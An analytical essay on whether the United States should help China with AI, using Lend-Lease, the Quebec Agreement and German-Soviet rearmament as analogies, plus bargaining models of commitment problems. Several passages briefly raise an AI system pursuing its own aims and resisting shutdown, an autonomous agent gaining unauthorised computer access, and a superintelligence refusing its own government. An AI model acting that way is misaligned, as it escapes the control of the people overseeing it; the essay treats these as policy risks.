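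The premise that help goes mainly to fighting the common danger is harder to confirm. In his 1993 draft, Harrison suggests that about 50 cents of each Lend-Lease dollar led to higher Soviet defence spending, while the rest kept workers alive and maintained factories and stocks. He presents this split as only plausible, because American goods were partly interchangeable with Soviet ones. For example, American rations fed soldiers and so left Soviet food for civilians. He also notes that 50 cents understates the military effect, since American trucks and radios made Soviet weapons more effective.

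Harrison's later figures, in the table above, suggest that defence took a declining share of additional resources. Between 1942 and 1943 the total available to the Soviet Union grew by 29.9 billion roubles, of which defence took 11.8 billion, or about 40 per cent. Between 1943 and 1944 it grew by 38.8 billion, of which defence took only 4 billion, or about 10 per cent. These totals include the Soviet Union's own output, so they do not show how American goods were used. The Soviet government was also recovering territory full of hungry people. Even so, an extra shipment in 1944 probably did more for the civilian economy, and less for the fight against Germany, than one in 1942.

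### What the aid did for post-war Soviet power

American trucks helped the Red Army to win and to advance westward. Not Even Past, a history website, argues that the Soviet Union would have defeated Germany without Lend-Lease, but that the aid helped Soviet troops reach Eastern Europe before the western armies did. If so, Lend-Lease did less to defeat Germany, and more to strengthen the Soviet Union's later position, than Harrison's 2024 account implies.

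The effect on the post-war economy is less certain. In 1944 and 1945, industrial goods, vehicles and petroleum products made up 55 per cent of Lend-Lease deliveries by value, up from 41 per cent in 1941 to 1943. In a 1993 draft, Harrison infers that the Soviet Union received a significant amount of equipment that it could not install until after the war. He also cites an estimate by the Russian economist Grigorii Khanin that imports supplied two-fifths of the investment in metal-cutting machine tools between 1941 and 1950. Khanin's figure combines Lend-Lease with post-war reparations, so it does not show how much aid alone contributed. Harrison thinks that wartime aid may have done little more than prevent further damage to the workforce and to industry.

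If Harrison is right about 1942, however, the aid added far more to Soviet power than any machine tool could have, because it kept the Soviet state from collapsing. The help that prevented a German victory also made the later Soviet domination of Eastern Europe possible. A helper cannot avoid this kind of harm by choosing its shipments carefully, because a partner has to survive to share the fighting.

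### Whether Roosevelt was too generous

Sean McMeekin's *Stalin's War* (2021) is a prominent recent attack on the policy. According to Prospect's *Should Britain have gone to war with Stalin as well as Hitler?* (2021), McMeekin argues that Britain should have fought both dictators after their 1939 pact and bombed the Baku oil fields that supplied them. He thinks the democracies missed that chance and then gave Stalin far too much. Law & Liberty's sympathetic review, *A Hollow Victory in the “Good War”*, summarises his charge that Stalin received more territory, influence and equipment than he expected and gave nothing in return because Roosevelt never asked.

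McMeekin makes two separate claims, that the Allies should not have helped Stalin and that they should have demanded more from him in return. A review of *Stalin's War* on ericlee.info points out that if only American aid kept the Soviet regime alive, as McMeekin maintains, then withholding it would have meant a German victory in the east. Germany planned to starve 30 million Slavs and send Ukraine's food to Germans. Anyone who accepts McMeekin's high estimate of the aid's effect and still argues against giving it therefore has to show that this outcome would have been better than Stalin's victory.

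Edele rejects McMeekin's account of why the Allies helped Stalin, and says that most historians regard Stalin's regime as the lesser evil. He also accuses McMeekin of misusing evidence, notably by attributing words to Stalin that do not appear in the Soviet record of a May 1941 speech. But he considers it arguable that Roosevelt was naive in dealing with Stalin, and that both Roosevelt and Churchill were wilfully blind to Stalin's crimes. So a reader can think the alliance was necessary and still criticise its terms.

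The terms were generous. The National WWII Museum reports that Roosevelt stopped requiring the Soviet Union to justify its requests, though other recipients still had to justify theirs. According to Harrison's 1993 draft, Roosevelt could have asked for concessions such as information about the Soviet economy and armed forces or restrictions on Soviet conduct in Eastern Europe. He believed that such conditions would hinder the fight against Germany, and that aid without them would reduce Soviet mistrust. Soviet leaders had hesitated to accept Lend-Lease in the late summer of 1941, perhaps because they feared conditions, until the threat to Leningrad and Moscow became clear that September.

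Some conditions on the aid would have depended more on Stalin's word than others. He could have promised free elections in Poland and broken that promise once his army was there. He had already agreed in 1942 to support freer trade after the war, and by 1945 his government was unwilling to pay for much of what it had received. Requiring information about how the Soviet Union was using American goods would have been a safer condition, because the United States could have demanded it before each new shipment. Harrison thinks the policy had no good alternative, but his argument applies more directly to whether to send the aid than to whether to ask for this information.

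Roosevelt's bargaining position also improved during the war. In 1942 a dispute over terms might have delayed supplies while the Soviet Union was close to defeat. After the victories of 1943 he could have risked a delay more easily, although the western Allies still wanted the Red Army to engage most German forces until the landings in France in June 1944. By then each shipment was averting less danger and probably adding more to Soviet post-war strength. The case for sending industrial equipment without conditions in 1944 and 1945 is therefore much weaker than the strong case for aid in 1942.

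The United States stopped aiding the Soviet Union when the danger passed. It suspended shipments on 12 May 1945, just after Germany's surrender, and ended them in September. Soviet officials asked three times for large loans, including one of $6 billion in January 1945, but never got them. Ending the aid prevented further gains, but the Red Army remained in Eastern Europe.

### Whether AI presents a comparable danger

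Loss of control of AI systems is the clearest candidate for a common danger. A system that pursued its own aims and could not be shut down would threaten the Chinese Communist Party and the US government alike, whichever country had built it. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that the two countries share an interest in human survival, though their interests diverge over how AI will distribute power. They also expect China to develop very powerful AI eventually, despite American export controls. If so, the US government cannot remove the danger by regulating only American companies.

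Misuse by third parties is another possible common danger. Brundage and Werner warn that as the leading countries advance, others find it easier to copy their systems, and someone could use a language model specialised in biochemistry to create and release a new pathogen. Neither government would gain from that. This case is closer to 1941 in that the attacker is separate from both partners. However, the attacker's tools may come from the partners. Criminals can download open-weight models as easily as customers can, so China could reduce the danger by restricting their release, but its companies use those releases to compete.

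American and Chinese officials have not always agreed that they share a danger. When American officials raised runaway AI at the Geneva talks in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated it as an academic concern and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that China tends to see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. The discussions revived two years later because Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. That alarm is better evidence of a shared fear of cyberattacks than of losing control of AI.

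In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the talks a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't necessarily mean the talks will focus on systems far more capable than people. In their statements, China called the talks an AI dialogue, and both governments promised only to exchange views on risks and benefits.

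Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described emergencies that the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one government might alert the other when an autonomous AI agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks. A government can report its own accident fairly easily, but it will be less forthcoming about an attack that its own agencies might have carried out.

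The channel is weak evidence of how much either side would give up. Sending a warning adds little to a rival's power, so even a slight reduction in danger justifies it. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most the relationship can bear, because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. In late November, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury secretary announced this in an interview, and no written statement from the talks included it.

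A mistake could also do more harm than in most alliances. Soviet power after 1945 was a grave problem for the United States, but it did not let Stalin impose his will on Washington. A partner that gained a decisive advantage through AI might impose its will, and might make its rule permanent. Someone who considers permanent rule by the other side about as bad as extinction would set both losses at 100. Help would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of disaster by more percentage points than it added to the chance of dominance. In the illustrative example, both changes are eight points, so helping would bring no net gain.

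### When helping a racer feeds the danger

Hitler's armies existed whether or not the United States helped Stalin, and every German tank the Red Army destroyed reduced the common danger. With AI, the competitors themselves are building the dangerous systems, so help that speeds up a partner may raise the chance of the disaster it is meant to prevent. In the comparison above, if help raised the chance of disaster from 20 to 24 per cent instead of lowering it to 12, the helper would lose 4 from the greater danger and 4.8 from the partner's added power.

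The reply does not rule out all help. A partner that is going to build powerful AI anyway will be less dangerous if its systems are safer, so the result depends on how much the help improves safety and how much it speeds up development. If a partner launches four risky systems in the next few years, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 18.5 per cent. If help reduces the risk of each launch to 4 per cent and changes nothing else, the total falls to 15.1 per cent. But if the help also makes development cheaper and the partner launches six systems, the total rises to 21.7 per cent, even though each system is safer. With five launches, the total is about the same as it would be without help.

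Chips and powerful models are poor candidates for this kind of help because they mostly increase speed, even though they are the closest equivalent to the trucks and aircraft of Lend-Lease. The analogy with the wartime alliance is therefore misleading as a justification for transferring capability. It supports help that makes accidents or misuse less likely without giving the partner much reason or ability to go faster. For example, Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government pay to fix weaknesses in widely used open-source software, which would protect Chinese computers as well as American ones.

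To reduce the danger, Brundage and Werner also want the United States to assure China that it will not use AI to undermine the Chinese government. If Chinese leaders come to believe that American AI threatens the Party's rule, they may cut corners on safety, consolidate China's AI industry around one national champion, or even go to war. The assurance would transfer no technology and might slow the race. But Chinese leaders would have to believe that the United States would keep its word even after its AI became powerful enough to let it break that word safely.

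## Why promises fail when the balance of power is shifting

Any government that is about to become much stronger has trouble reassuring others, just as the United States would if it promised not to use AI against the Chinese Communist Party. Officials may sincerely intend to keep a promise today and still find, three years later, that breaking it serves them better than keeping it.

Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a bargain both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight at all, since war is so destructive that some peaceful division of what they are fighting over would leave both better off. One of his answers is that states hide or exaggerate their strength, so they cannot find the right division. Another is that they can find it but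 cannot trust each other to keep to it. This lack of trust can lead to war even when both sides agree about who is stronger and fully understand each other's aims.

### A bargain over two years

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that such bargains break down when power shifts far and fast. A small example loosely based on his model shows why. Two sides compete for a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. One side is stronger now but declining, and the other is rising. If they fight now, the winner takes both years' prizes, but the conflict destroys a share d of their value. The rising side would win a fight with probability p1 this year or p2 next year.

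By fighting now, the declining side can expect 2(1 − p1)(1 − d). If it waits, the rising side could get p2(1 − d) next year by fighting, so it will accept nothing less. The declining side is then left with 1 − p2(1 − d) next year. Even if it keeps the whole of this year's prize, its total is only 2 − p2(1 − d). It therefore prefers conflict now if

2(1 − p1)(1 − d) > 2 − p2(1 − d).

When p1 and d are both 0.1, the left side is 1.62, and the bargain breaks once p2 passes about 0.42.

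| Rising side's chance of winning next year | Declining side's total if both wait | Declining side's total from conflict now | Rising side's total if both wait | Rising side's total from conflict now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 0.42 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

Suppose the rising side's chance of winning next year would be 0.3 without help. Both sides then prefer to wait. Now suppose the declining side, hoping to secure good relations, sends aid that will raise this chance to 0.6. Waiting is then worth only 1.46 to the declining side, so it does better by attacking the rising side before the aid takes effect. If it waits anyway, it ends up 0.27 worse off than if it had sent no aid.

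The recipient can also end up worse off. If the aid provokes a conflict, the recipient gets 0.18 instead of the 0.27 it would have got without aid. It would have done better to refuse the offer or accept only enough aid to raise its chance to about 0.4.

Both sides know they would do better than by fighting if the rising side took only 0.3 next year, which would leave the declining side with 1.7 in total. But next year the rising side could get 0.54 by threatening to fight, and nothing would stop it from doing so. The declining side knows this now, so it can't rely on a promise to take only 0.3.

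The result depends on how much fighting destroys. If it destroyed 20 per cent of the prizes, the bargain would hold until p2 reached 0.7, and if it destroyed 30 per cent, no shift in power could break the bargain. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so the example gives little reason to expect one nuclear power to launch an all-out attack on another because it is falling behind in AI. Sabotage and cyberattacks on data centres are more plausible, since a worried government might hope to limit the resulting destruction.

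A bargain is more likely to break down in a longer contest. In Powell's version, which has no final year, it breaks down if both sides are patient enough and the rise in power exceeds d/(1 − d). That threshold is about 0.11 when d is 0.1, so even the unaided rise from 0.1 to 0.3 would be too much. The rising side can offer the whole of this year's prize only once, which can't make up for what the other side would lose every year afterwards.

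### Fear of a worse peace

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 saw Russian power growing and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which could have destabilised Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He argues that fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

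A concession can create the same problem if it is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared he might use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war that Fearon says both wished to avoid. Advanced chips are similar in that they give the recipient leverage in the next negotiation, in addition to their direct value.

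It also matters whether power shifts in one large step or many small ones. Powell shows that two sides can get through a long series of concessions without fighting if each concession changes the balance only slightly. But the rising side asks for a little more each time, stopping just short of what would make the other side fight. A government that helps a rival gradually may therefore avoid a rupture and still lose its position.

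Better information does not necessarily help. Powell points out that Britain was deeply unsure of Hitler's ambitions during the 1930s and became more willing to fight as it grew surer of them. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Exchanging information about AI could similarly make conflict more likely if it revealed that one side was about to pull far ahead.

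The rising side can help by limiting its own growth. In the two-year example, a side that could reach 0.6 does better by stopping at about 0.4, because it then gets roughly 0.36 in peace instead of 0.18 in a conflict. Fearon sees this logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains. The equivalent in AI would be for the leader to cap its own lead. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead leaves more room for safety, so a cautious leader would lose some of that room by capping its lead.

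### How the case for racing undermines itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to superintelligence. They observe that people who want the United States to race assume superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. These people also assume that states are reasonably rational, know what is at stake and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but ask what would follow if both were true, and find three dangers.

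The first danger is war. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, a rational Chinese government would see it as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, gambling that it could keep the war limited. Secrecy would not easily prevent this, because China has more reason to use force if its spies can't steal the research. If they can steal it, the United States does not gain much of a lead.

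Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but that is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres and power supplies. Or China might think its chance of winning was good enough to leave the American project alone. But the race would then be so close that the United States would not have the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work.

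The second danger is losing control of the AI system, which would be catastrophic if the system could overpower any army. Katzke and Futerman also argue that only very rapid progress would produce a decisive lead, because rivals could keep up with slow progress. Rapid progress would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

The third danger is that the company, project leader or security agency that controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country as the United States had over its rivals. The American public would then depend on the goodwill of a few people, which weakens the argument that racing protects democracy.

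Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will too.

That low figure depends on how little the lone winner gets. If winning alone were worth 9.5, a state would need to be 67 per cent sure that its rival would cooperate, and if it were worth more than 10, no assurance would be enough. Katzke and Futerman's reasoning should persuade a government that expects victory to bring war, loss of control or a coup, but a government confident of avoiding all three will value victory much more highly.

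They also give an example in which a worried government races anyway. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance it will lose control of it. If it does not build one, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would make restraint the better choice.

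Fearon doubts that stag hunts explain much conflict between states. He thinks two governments that want the same outcome and only need to coordinate should be able to arrange it by talking, and he calls it "farfetched" to suppose otherwise. Katzke and Futerman can answer that political leaders don't yet understand the dangers. But the race may also continue because at least one government would prefer to win alone, or because each fears that the other is secretly pulling ahead, and talking would not by itself solve either problem.

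Even so, an agreement not to build superintelligence has an advantage over aid. As long as both sides keep it, neither gains the sudden increase in power that makes promises worthless. Katzke and Futerman accept that no realistic pledge could bind a state that thought its survival was at stake, so they rely on each side being able to see what the other is doing. They expect a superintelligence project to be hard to hide, though they concede that more efficient methods, or training spread across many sites, could change that.

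### If no lead proves decisive

This assumes that one side could gain a lasting and overwhelming advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country that develops superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. That estimate is a personal judgement, and other writers are more doubtful.

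Anthropic warns in *2028*, a May 2026 policy paper, that the word "race" can give the false impression of a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest in which adoption and exports matter as well as model quality. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal lead in AI models would turn into military domination. He names manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances as strengths that a better model would not automatically overcome.

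If the doubters are right, promises become easier to trust. Fearon compares states that face a large first-strike advantage to two gunslingers, each of whom prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Fear of retaliation doesn't restrain them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. A country that has merely fallen behind in AI can still retaliate by cancelling trade, withholding minerals, building up its forces or breaking its own side of the agreement, so the leader has something to lose by cheating.

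A race is also less urgent if no lead would be decisive. A country that came second might lose markets and influence, but not its independence, so its government would have less reason to skip safety tests. But trying to gain a lead in order to dictate terms would be less likely to work.

Governments don't know which of these worlds they are in, and a modest chance of a decisive lead may be enough to break a bargain. Suppose that in the two-year example there is a 25 per cent chance that the rising side is certain to win next year, and that otherwise its chance of winning is only 0.2. Its average chance of winning is then 0.4, and the bargain just holds. If the chance of a decisive lead is 30 per cent, the average rises to 0.44 and the declining side prefers conflict, even though it thinks a decisive lead is unlikely.

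### Gaining a lead first and bargaining afterwards

In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies, which he called an entente, should take the lead in AI and bargain from strength. The coalition would secure its supply chain, expand quickly and block authoritarian governments' access to inputs such as semiconductors. As *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes him, it would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)". It would also offer to share the benefits of AI (the carrot) with a growing group of countries in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy.

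Amodei has since changed his view of speed more than his view of who should lead. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In May, Anthropic said stricter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It supported talking to Chinese experts in the meantime, but thought "the prospects for productive engagement are best" when the United States is far ahead. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found the same outlook in an essay Amodei published in June, which presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would wall themselves off from autocracies.

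By September, Amodei wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that these steps need not happen strictly in order, so talks with Beijing would not have to wait for the democracies to agree. But he would slow down only as far as the democracies' lead allows, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wants to restrict China's access to chips.

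A developer or state has good reasons to want a lead before negotiating. In the race models, a large lead can make both sides more careful. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. The weak point of the plan is the leader's own credibility. These reasons may help persuade the follower to sign an agreement, but they don't make the leader keep it.

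Suppose the leader would win a conflict with probability 0.6 today and 0.95 next year, and that conflict again destroys a tenth of the prizes. The follower can expect 0.72 by fighting now. If it waits, it can count on only about 0.15 next year, whatever the leader promises. Now suppose the leader offers it 0.3 this year and half of next year's prize. If the follower believed the offer, it would expect 0.8 and accept. But because the leader will be able to take back most of the second payment, the follower expects only about 0.45 and prefers to fight.

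The leader could still avoid a conflict by giving the follower at least 0.58 of this year's prize. It would keep about 1.28 over the two years, which is more than the 1.08 it could expect from a conflict. A bargain therefore has to favour the follower early, while it can still do damage. The entente does the opposite, denying the rival chips now and offering to share the benefits later.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the entente strategy goes against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, first published in Current Affairs, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another. In the two-year example, the follower would be right to feel threatened even if the leader's aims were purely defensive, because the follower's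 position next year depends on the leader's power.

Amodei's tone has drawn criticism too. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader argues that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after he has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Politer language might make Chinese officials more willing to negotiate, but it would not make an American promise easier to enforce.

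Other people's statements may have done more harm to American credibility. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The newspaper might have said that about almost any American plan, but it is hard to reassure China that the winner will share when the American president has said that winning is what counts.

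Advocates of an early deal would start with restraint. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), a Korea Times opinion article, treats a slowdown as the precondition for building ways to verify compliance, assess dangerous capabilities and monitor incidents. It expects voluntary pledges between laboratories to lead eventually to binding rules and an international enforcement body. Early on, neither side knows for certain who will win, so each has some reason to accept terms that protect the loser.

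The United States is already ahead, and an agreement signed today has to hold through a later shift in power. The route described in The Korea Times leaves the binding rules until the end, when one side may no longer need them. To last, an early deal would have to limit the shift, compensate the trailing side in advance, or preserve that side's ability to retaliate.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that future technology might make a dominant state's promises believable. Reliable lie detection could show that leaders intended to keep the treaties they signed, or a superintelligence might refuse to help its own government overpower other countries. Both ideas are speculative. The government could retrain the AI, and a leader who passed a lie detector test might leave office before the promise had to be kept. The United States has already broken off an agreement with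 Britain, its ally, on a decisive technology after a change of president.

### Britain, the United States and the atomic bomb

In 1941 British scientists were ahead in research on the atomic bomb. That October, Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly, but the British government responded coolly. Within a year the much larger American programme had overtaken Britain's. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset" and urged a merger while Britain still had something to contribute. By January 1943 American officials had cut off most of the exchange.

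Churchill got the collaboration restored through the Quebec Agreement, which he and Roosevelt signed in August 1943. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. Britain let the American president decide its fair share of any post-war industrial benefits. British scientists then joined the Manhattan Project. In September 1944, at Hyde Park, the two leaders agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both decided to end it.

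Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Japan surrendered in August. That November, President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement calling for "full and effective" cooperation on atomic energy. Nine months later, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, also known as the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing information on atomic weapons with any other country, including Britain.

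Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement, because Roosevelt and Churchill had kept it secret. A public treaty approved by the Senate might have lasted longer. But Truman knew he had promised cooperation and signed the act anyway. By then the war was over, the United States had the bomb, and it no longer needed much from British scientists.

Britain's bargaining position was now poor. In January 1948 it gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of technical information. The British government had decided a year earlier to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. In the autumn of 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. The following summer Congress amended the act to allow the sharing of weapons designs with allies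 that had made "substantial progress" on their own. Britain was the only one that qualified, and the two governments signed a new agreement in July 1958.

Shared values did not keep the United States to its promise to Britain. Cooperation ended when Britain had little to offer and resumed when Britain had a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet threat seemed more urgent. But because the two countries shared values, Britain had no reason to fear an American attack, which made the breach much less dangerous. Britain lost time, money and influence, but not its independence. China could not expect to lose so little from a broken American promise, so it has a stronger reason than Britain had to build its own AI systems, whatever the United States offers to share.

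## How help can strengthen a later rival

Continued American help would have given Britain the atomic bomb sooner, but Britain built one without it. Anyone thinking of helping a rival has to make the same comparison in advance, between what the rival would have with help and without it.

Entrenchment is a lasting gain in a partner's power that would have come later or not at all without the cooperation. A partner that grows stronger while receiving help might have grown just as fast without it, so its growth alone does not show that the help entrenched it.

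### Estimating the gain

An estimate of entrenchment should include both how much sooner the rival gets a capability and any lasting position it would not otherwise have reached. Suppose that each month in which a rival has a certain capability does the helper 1 unit of harm. Help that brings the capability forward by three months does 3 units of harm, and afterwards the rival is no stronger than it would have been. Now suppose the help creates an industry, so that the rival gets the capability three years early and also gains factories, customers and experienced staff that it would never have had. The early capability does 36 units of harm. If the lasting position does another half a unit a month for ten years, the total is 96 units.

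Moving a rival forward by three months can matter a great deal, because a front-runner with a lead of six to nine months would lose between a third and a half of it. But the helper may gain too, in which case its lead shrinks only by the difference between the two gains. If a joint project moves the rival forward by three months and the helper by two, the lead shrinks by one month.

A common argument for a deal, that the rival would soon have developed the capability anyway, is decisive only if it is almost certainly true. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival would have needed only three more months without help, and a 30 per cent chance that it would have needed ten years. Help then brings the capability forward by about 38 months on average, even though three months is the likelier figure. If the chance that the rival needed only three months is 98 per cent, the average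 falls to about five months.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the help. The best evidence of how much it mattered is usually whether other suppliers offered the same thing, how far the partner had got on its own, and whether its progress slowed once the help stopped.

### What a helper can take back

Help reaches a partner through several channels, and a helper that regrets it can close some of them more fully than others.

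| What the helper provides | What it can stop later | What the partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Updates and corrections | Every copy, and whatever it develops from them |
| Unwritten know-how | Visits and advice | What its staff have learned, for as long as they use it |
| Trained people | New training places | The people, unless they emigrate |
| Money | Future payments | Whatever it has already bought |
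| Production capacity | Spare parts, software and foreign engineers | Buildings and machines, which may stand idle without those supplies |
| Legitimacy | The helper's own recognition | Relations with others who followed the helper's example |

Unwritten know-how is skill that people cannot fully explain on paper, such as telling from small signs that a weld will fail or that a large AI training run is about to go wrong. People mostly learn it by working together for months or years, so a helper that changes its mind can stop teaching it partway. A customer or a thief can copy a set of drawings in minutes, but the drawings are much less useful to someone without that know-how.

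A helper keeps the most control over a partner's production capacity when that capacity depends on supplies the partner cannot make or buy elsewhere. This is one argument for exporting chips but not the machines that make them. The helper loses that control once the partner finds a substitute.

### The German army's secret bases in the Soviet Union

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from making aircraft, tanks, submarines and poison gas. Soviet Russia was emerging from a civil war that had ruined its arms industry. Military leaders in both countries wanted to destroy Poland, which held former German and Russian land. According to the historian Ian Ona Johnson in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army, also wanted a place beyond the reach of Allied inspectors to develop banned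 weapons and keep specialists in work. Leon Trotsky, who headed the Red Army, also wanted foreign capital, engineers and training for his officers.

Cooperation between Germany and Soviet Russia began with industry. German firms leased and ran Soviet factories, mines and farms under agreements called concessions, and shared the profits with the Soviet state. Lenin signed the first one with a German firm in July 1921, and over the next 12 years the Red Army's negotiators worked on 255 concessions and technical aid agreements with German companies. In April 1922 the two governments normalised relations in the Treaty of Rapallo. Germany was the first capitalist country to do this, so the treaty gave Moscow legitimacy as well as trade. The two countries then began working together on military projects in secret.

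The Reichswehr and the Soviet air force agreed on 15 April 1925 to set up a German flying school at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, according to Korrell (2007). Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived there over the years, according to Johnson's earlier War on the Rocks article, *Sowing the Wind*. Most of Germany's aircraft makers sent prototypes for testing. Soviet airmen trained alongside the Germans and had access to their technology. The Soviet air force also stole its partners' blueprints when they would not share as much as it wanted.

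The Kama tank school, near Kazan, taught more than 200 German and Soviet students. Krupp, Rheinmetall and Daimler sent engineers there to develop new tanks. The Red Army's head of mechanisation reported that Soviet designers had copied a suspension system, welded hulls, gun sights and observation devices from the Germans. The Germans adopted a three-man turret, which Johnson traces to the Soviet T-28 tank. It let the commander direct the tank while the others aimed and loaded the gun.

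Michael Mints, in a Russian review of Johnson's book *Faustian Bargain*, says that trials at Kama also led the Germans to put a radio in every tank. When Germany invaded in 1941, most Soviet tank commanders still had to aim the gun themselves, and only company commanders and above had radios in their tanks. The Soviet Union had therefore hosted trials that helped German crews outfight its own.

Joint work on poison gas started near Moscow in 1926 and later moved to Tomka, a larger site in the Saratov region. Scientists there tested ways of spraying gas from aircraft and were particularly interested in bombing cities. According to Mints, the results convinced German officers that gas was useless in a fast-moving war and that gas attacks on cities would cost too much and achieve too little. This lesson was valuable to the Reichswehr because it could spend its limited money on other weapons.

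Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and soon felt able to rearm openly at home, so the German bases in the Soviet Union closed. Germany kept its trained officers and what its engineers had learned, while the Soviet Union kept the sites and the factories. Korrell notes that after the Germans left Lipetsk in October 1933, the Red Army reopened an air force school there that was still operating in 2007.

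A helper that judges a project by its own profits can badly underestimate what it has given away. The Germans considered their two largest industrial ventures in the Soviet Union failures. These were an aircraft factory at Fili, outside Moscow, and Bersol, a chemical weapons plant near Samara. The Soviet government bought both in 1927. Fili had made only 150 aircraft under German management, but that was a large number for an air force that had 173 in working order in 1924. The factory later became the main Soviet producer of heavy bombers, and by 1936 Bersol was making four tons of mustard gas a day.

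Soviet tank production grew even faster, from 26 a year in 1928 to 3,121 in 1932. Johnson partly credits German help. He concludes that by the eve of the Second World War, most Soviet tank and chemical weapons production relied on factories that German firms had built, managed or equipped. Mints objects that sales of German machinery were ordinary trade, not military cooperation. This distinction matters little for estimating entrenchment, which depends on whether the Soviet Union could have bought similar machines elsewhere.

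### How the partners came to fight each other

The University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance* quotes Johnson's view that Germany "would not have been capable of starting a war" without this secret work. He argues mainly that the work let Germany rearm quickly. By 1933 the Reichswehr had prototypes, tactics and plans to expand quickly to 21 divisions. Several hundred of its roughly 4,000 officers had trained in the Soviet Union, and Mints says these men were central to building the new tank and air forces. Hitler tripled the size of the army within two years.

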